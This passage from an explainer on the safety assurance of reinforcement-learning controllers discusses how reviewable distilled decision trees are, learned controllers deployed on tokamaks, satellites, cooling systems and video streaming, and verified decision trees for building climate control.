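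Neither document explains how to build a safety argument for a policy trained by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) attempts this with AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Its example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, hitting obstacles or spending too long in unsafe zones. The joint aviation standard also draws on the original York method, so the adaptation could influence later rules.

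### Can a person review the tree?

Following a single decision through a tree is easy at almost any size. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal have about 1,800 internal nodes each, but a decision passes through at most 15 questions. The work of reviewing a whole policy, however, grows with the number of leaves. At one minute per leaf, a reviewer would need 16 minutes for the 31-node tree that plays simplified Pong, more than six hours for the 769-node Atari tree, and about 81 hours for VIPER's 9,757-node half-cheetah tree.

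A reviewer could spend 81 hours reading every rule in a distilled tree and still have no idea what the policy does over a whole run. Flight software can take longer to review because it often runs to tens of thousands of lines, but a programmer wrote those lines for a reason, usually in named sections that each do one job. A distilled tree may test the same variable in hundreds of places, and neighbouring leaves may differ only because of chance in the training data.

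Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested how well people can use a tree. Their method estimates how much each input contributed to the network's decisions and groups the decisions into one cluster per action. It then looks for a state on the boundary between each pair of clusters and labels it with the action the network chooses there. The video game Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so this gives 36 states. The researchers fitted a tree to these states, so it has at most 36 leaves.

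Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning each received the tree and worked out which action it would choose in four situations. Qian and Zhao recorded their accuracy and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method preserves people's comprehension and trust.

The task was much easier than a safety review. Participants had to find the tree's answer, which a computer does instantly, whereas a safety reviewer has to judge whether the answer is right. That would be almost impossible with this tree, because its inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. One path tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, and ends in action 7. A reader can't tell from these tests whether a ghost is nearby. Qian and Zhao acknowledge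 that the features lack meaning and plan to look for ones that people can interpret.

A trust rating is also poor evidence of safety, since people can trust a faulty tree. Bastani and colleagues needed a solver to discover the fault in the 31-node Pong tree, even though its variables are meaningful. Reading the tree only helped them locate the fault afterwards. Reading alone sometimes reveals a fault, as it did with Marton and colleagues' wall-following tree, but showing that a tree is safe over a whole run requires the verifier.

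For larger trees, it may help to split the explanation into levels, as Rieder and colleagues do for shields, but they have not yet tested this on people.

### Learned controllers on real equipment

Several controllers trained by reinforcement learning have left the simulator. Their operators kept them safe mainly with tests, operating limits and conventional backups.

One of the most demanding uses of a learned controller was on a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to send commands to the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times per second. They trained it entirely in a simulator, which ended an episode when the plasma or the coils left permitted limits. In the real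 experiments, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network at a fixed time.

The case for running the learned controller rested on simulation and on the limited consequences of failure. An experiment lasts a few seconds at most, and losing control of the plasma in a small research machine usually ruins only that experiment. The same evidence would be much weaker for a power plant, where a sudden loss of the plasma could damage the reactor wall.

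The University of Würzburg's LeLaR project took a similar approach in space. On 30 October 2025, during a nine-minute pass, a network trained in simulation turned the small research satellite InnoCube to a target orientation using its reaction wheels. Here too the evidence came from testing in conditions where the operators could tolerate a failure, since InnoCube also has a conventional attitude controller and a failed manoeuvre on such a satellite puts nobody in danger.

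Cooling systems have run under learned control for much longer, with stronger safeguards. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe Google's system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the best combination that satisfies safety constraints. It discards combinations whose predicted effect is too uncertain. The local control system checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant falls back on ordinary rules if something goes wrong.

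This design is close to a shield, because the final check does not depend on the networks. But the operators chose the limits from experience, and the published account does not prove that a safe action will always be available. That gap is less dangerous in cooling, where temperatures change slowly and a conventional controller has time to take over. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports later tests of a related system in two other facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

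A simpler copy of a network has also reached real users, though for reasons other than safety. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to choose the picture quality of videos on Facebook. They deployed a linear formula that approximates the network, because it is easier to build into a web page and to understand. In a week-long test with more than 30 million video sessions, the learned approach did better than the existing hand-written method. The evidence came from this test, and the worst likely failure was a blurry or interrupted video.

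No certified safety-critical system is publicly known to rely on a verified surrogate of a reinforcement-learning policy. The deployed controllers described here show that operators can do without one when failures do little harm or a conventional system can take over.

### Verified trees for heating and cooling

Building climate control is one of the applications where researchers have come closest to a practical verified decision tree. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) starts from a controller that learns a model of a building's temperature from past data. At each step, the controller tries random sequences of thermostat settings in the model and picks the most promising one. Because the search is random, the controller may choose different settings in the same situation, which makes it hard to verify.

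The researchers run this controller on situations resembling the building's past data and fit a decision tree to its choices. The tree always gives the same output for the same input. They check it against rules from building engineering, such as that it must not choose a setting that would further heat a room that is too warm or cool one that is too cold. A program can check such a rule exactly by going through the tree's leaves, and an engineer can correct a faulty leaf without retraining.

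In building simulations, the tree saved 68.4% more energy than the best earlier method and improved a measure of comfort by 14.8%. If the earlier method saved 10 units of energy, the tree would save about 17. The tree also needed 1,127 times less computation than the original controller, because it checks a few conditions instead of searching through many possible futures.

The rules about rooms that are too warm or too cold apply to single decisions, so checking them requires no model of the building. Whether the temperature will stay comfortable depends on the closed loop of controller and building, so the researchers use the learned temperature model to calculate the probability that it will. This part of the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and the model may be wrong if the weather or the use of the building changes. On a real building, an engineer could add fixed temperature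 limits that trigger a switch to an ordinary thermostat, as operators already do with unverified controllers.
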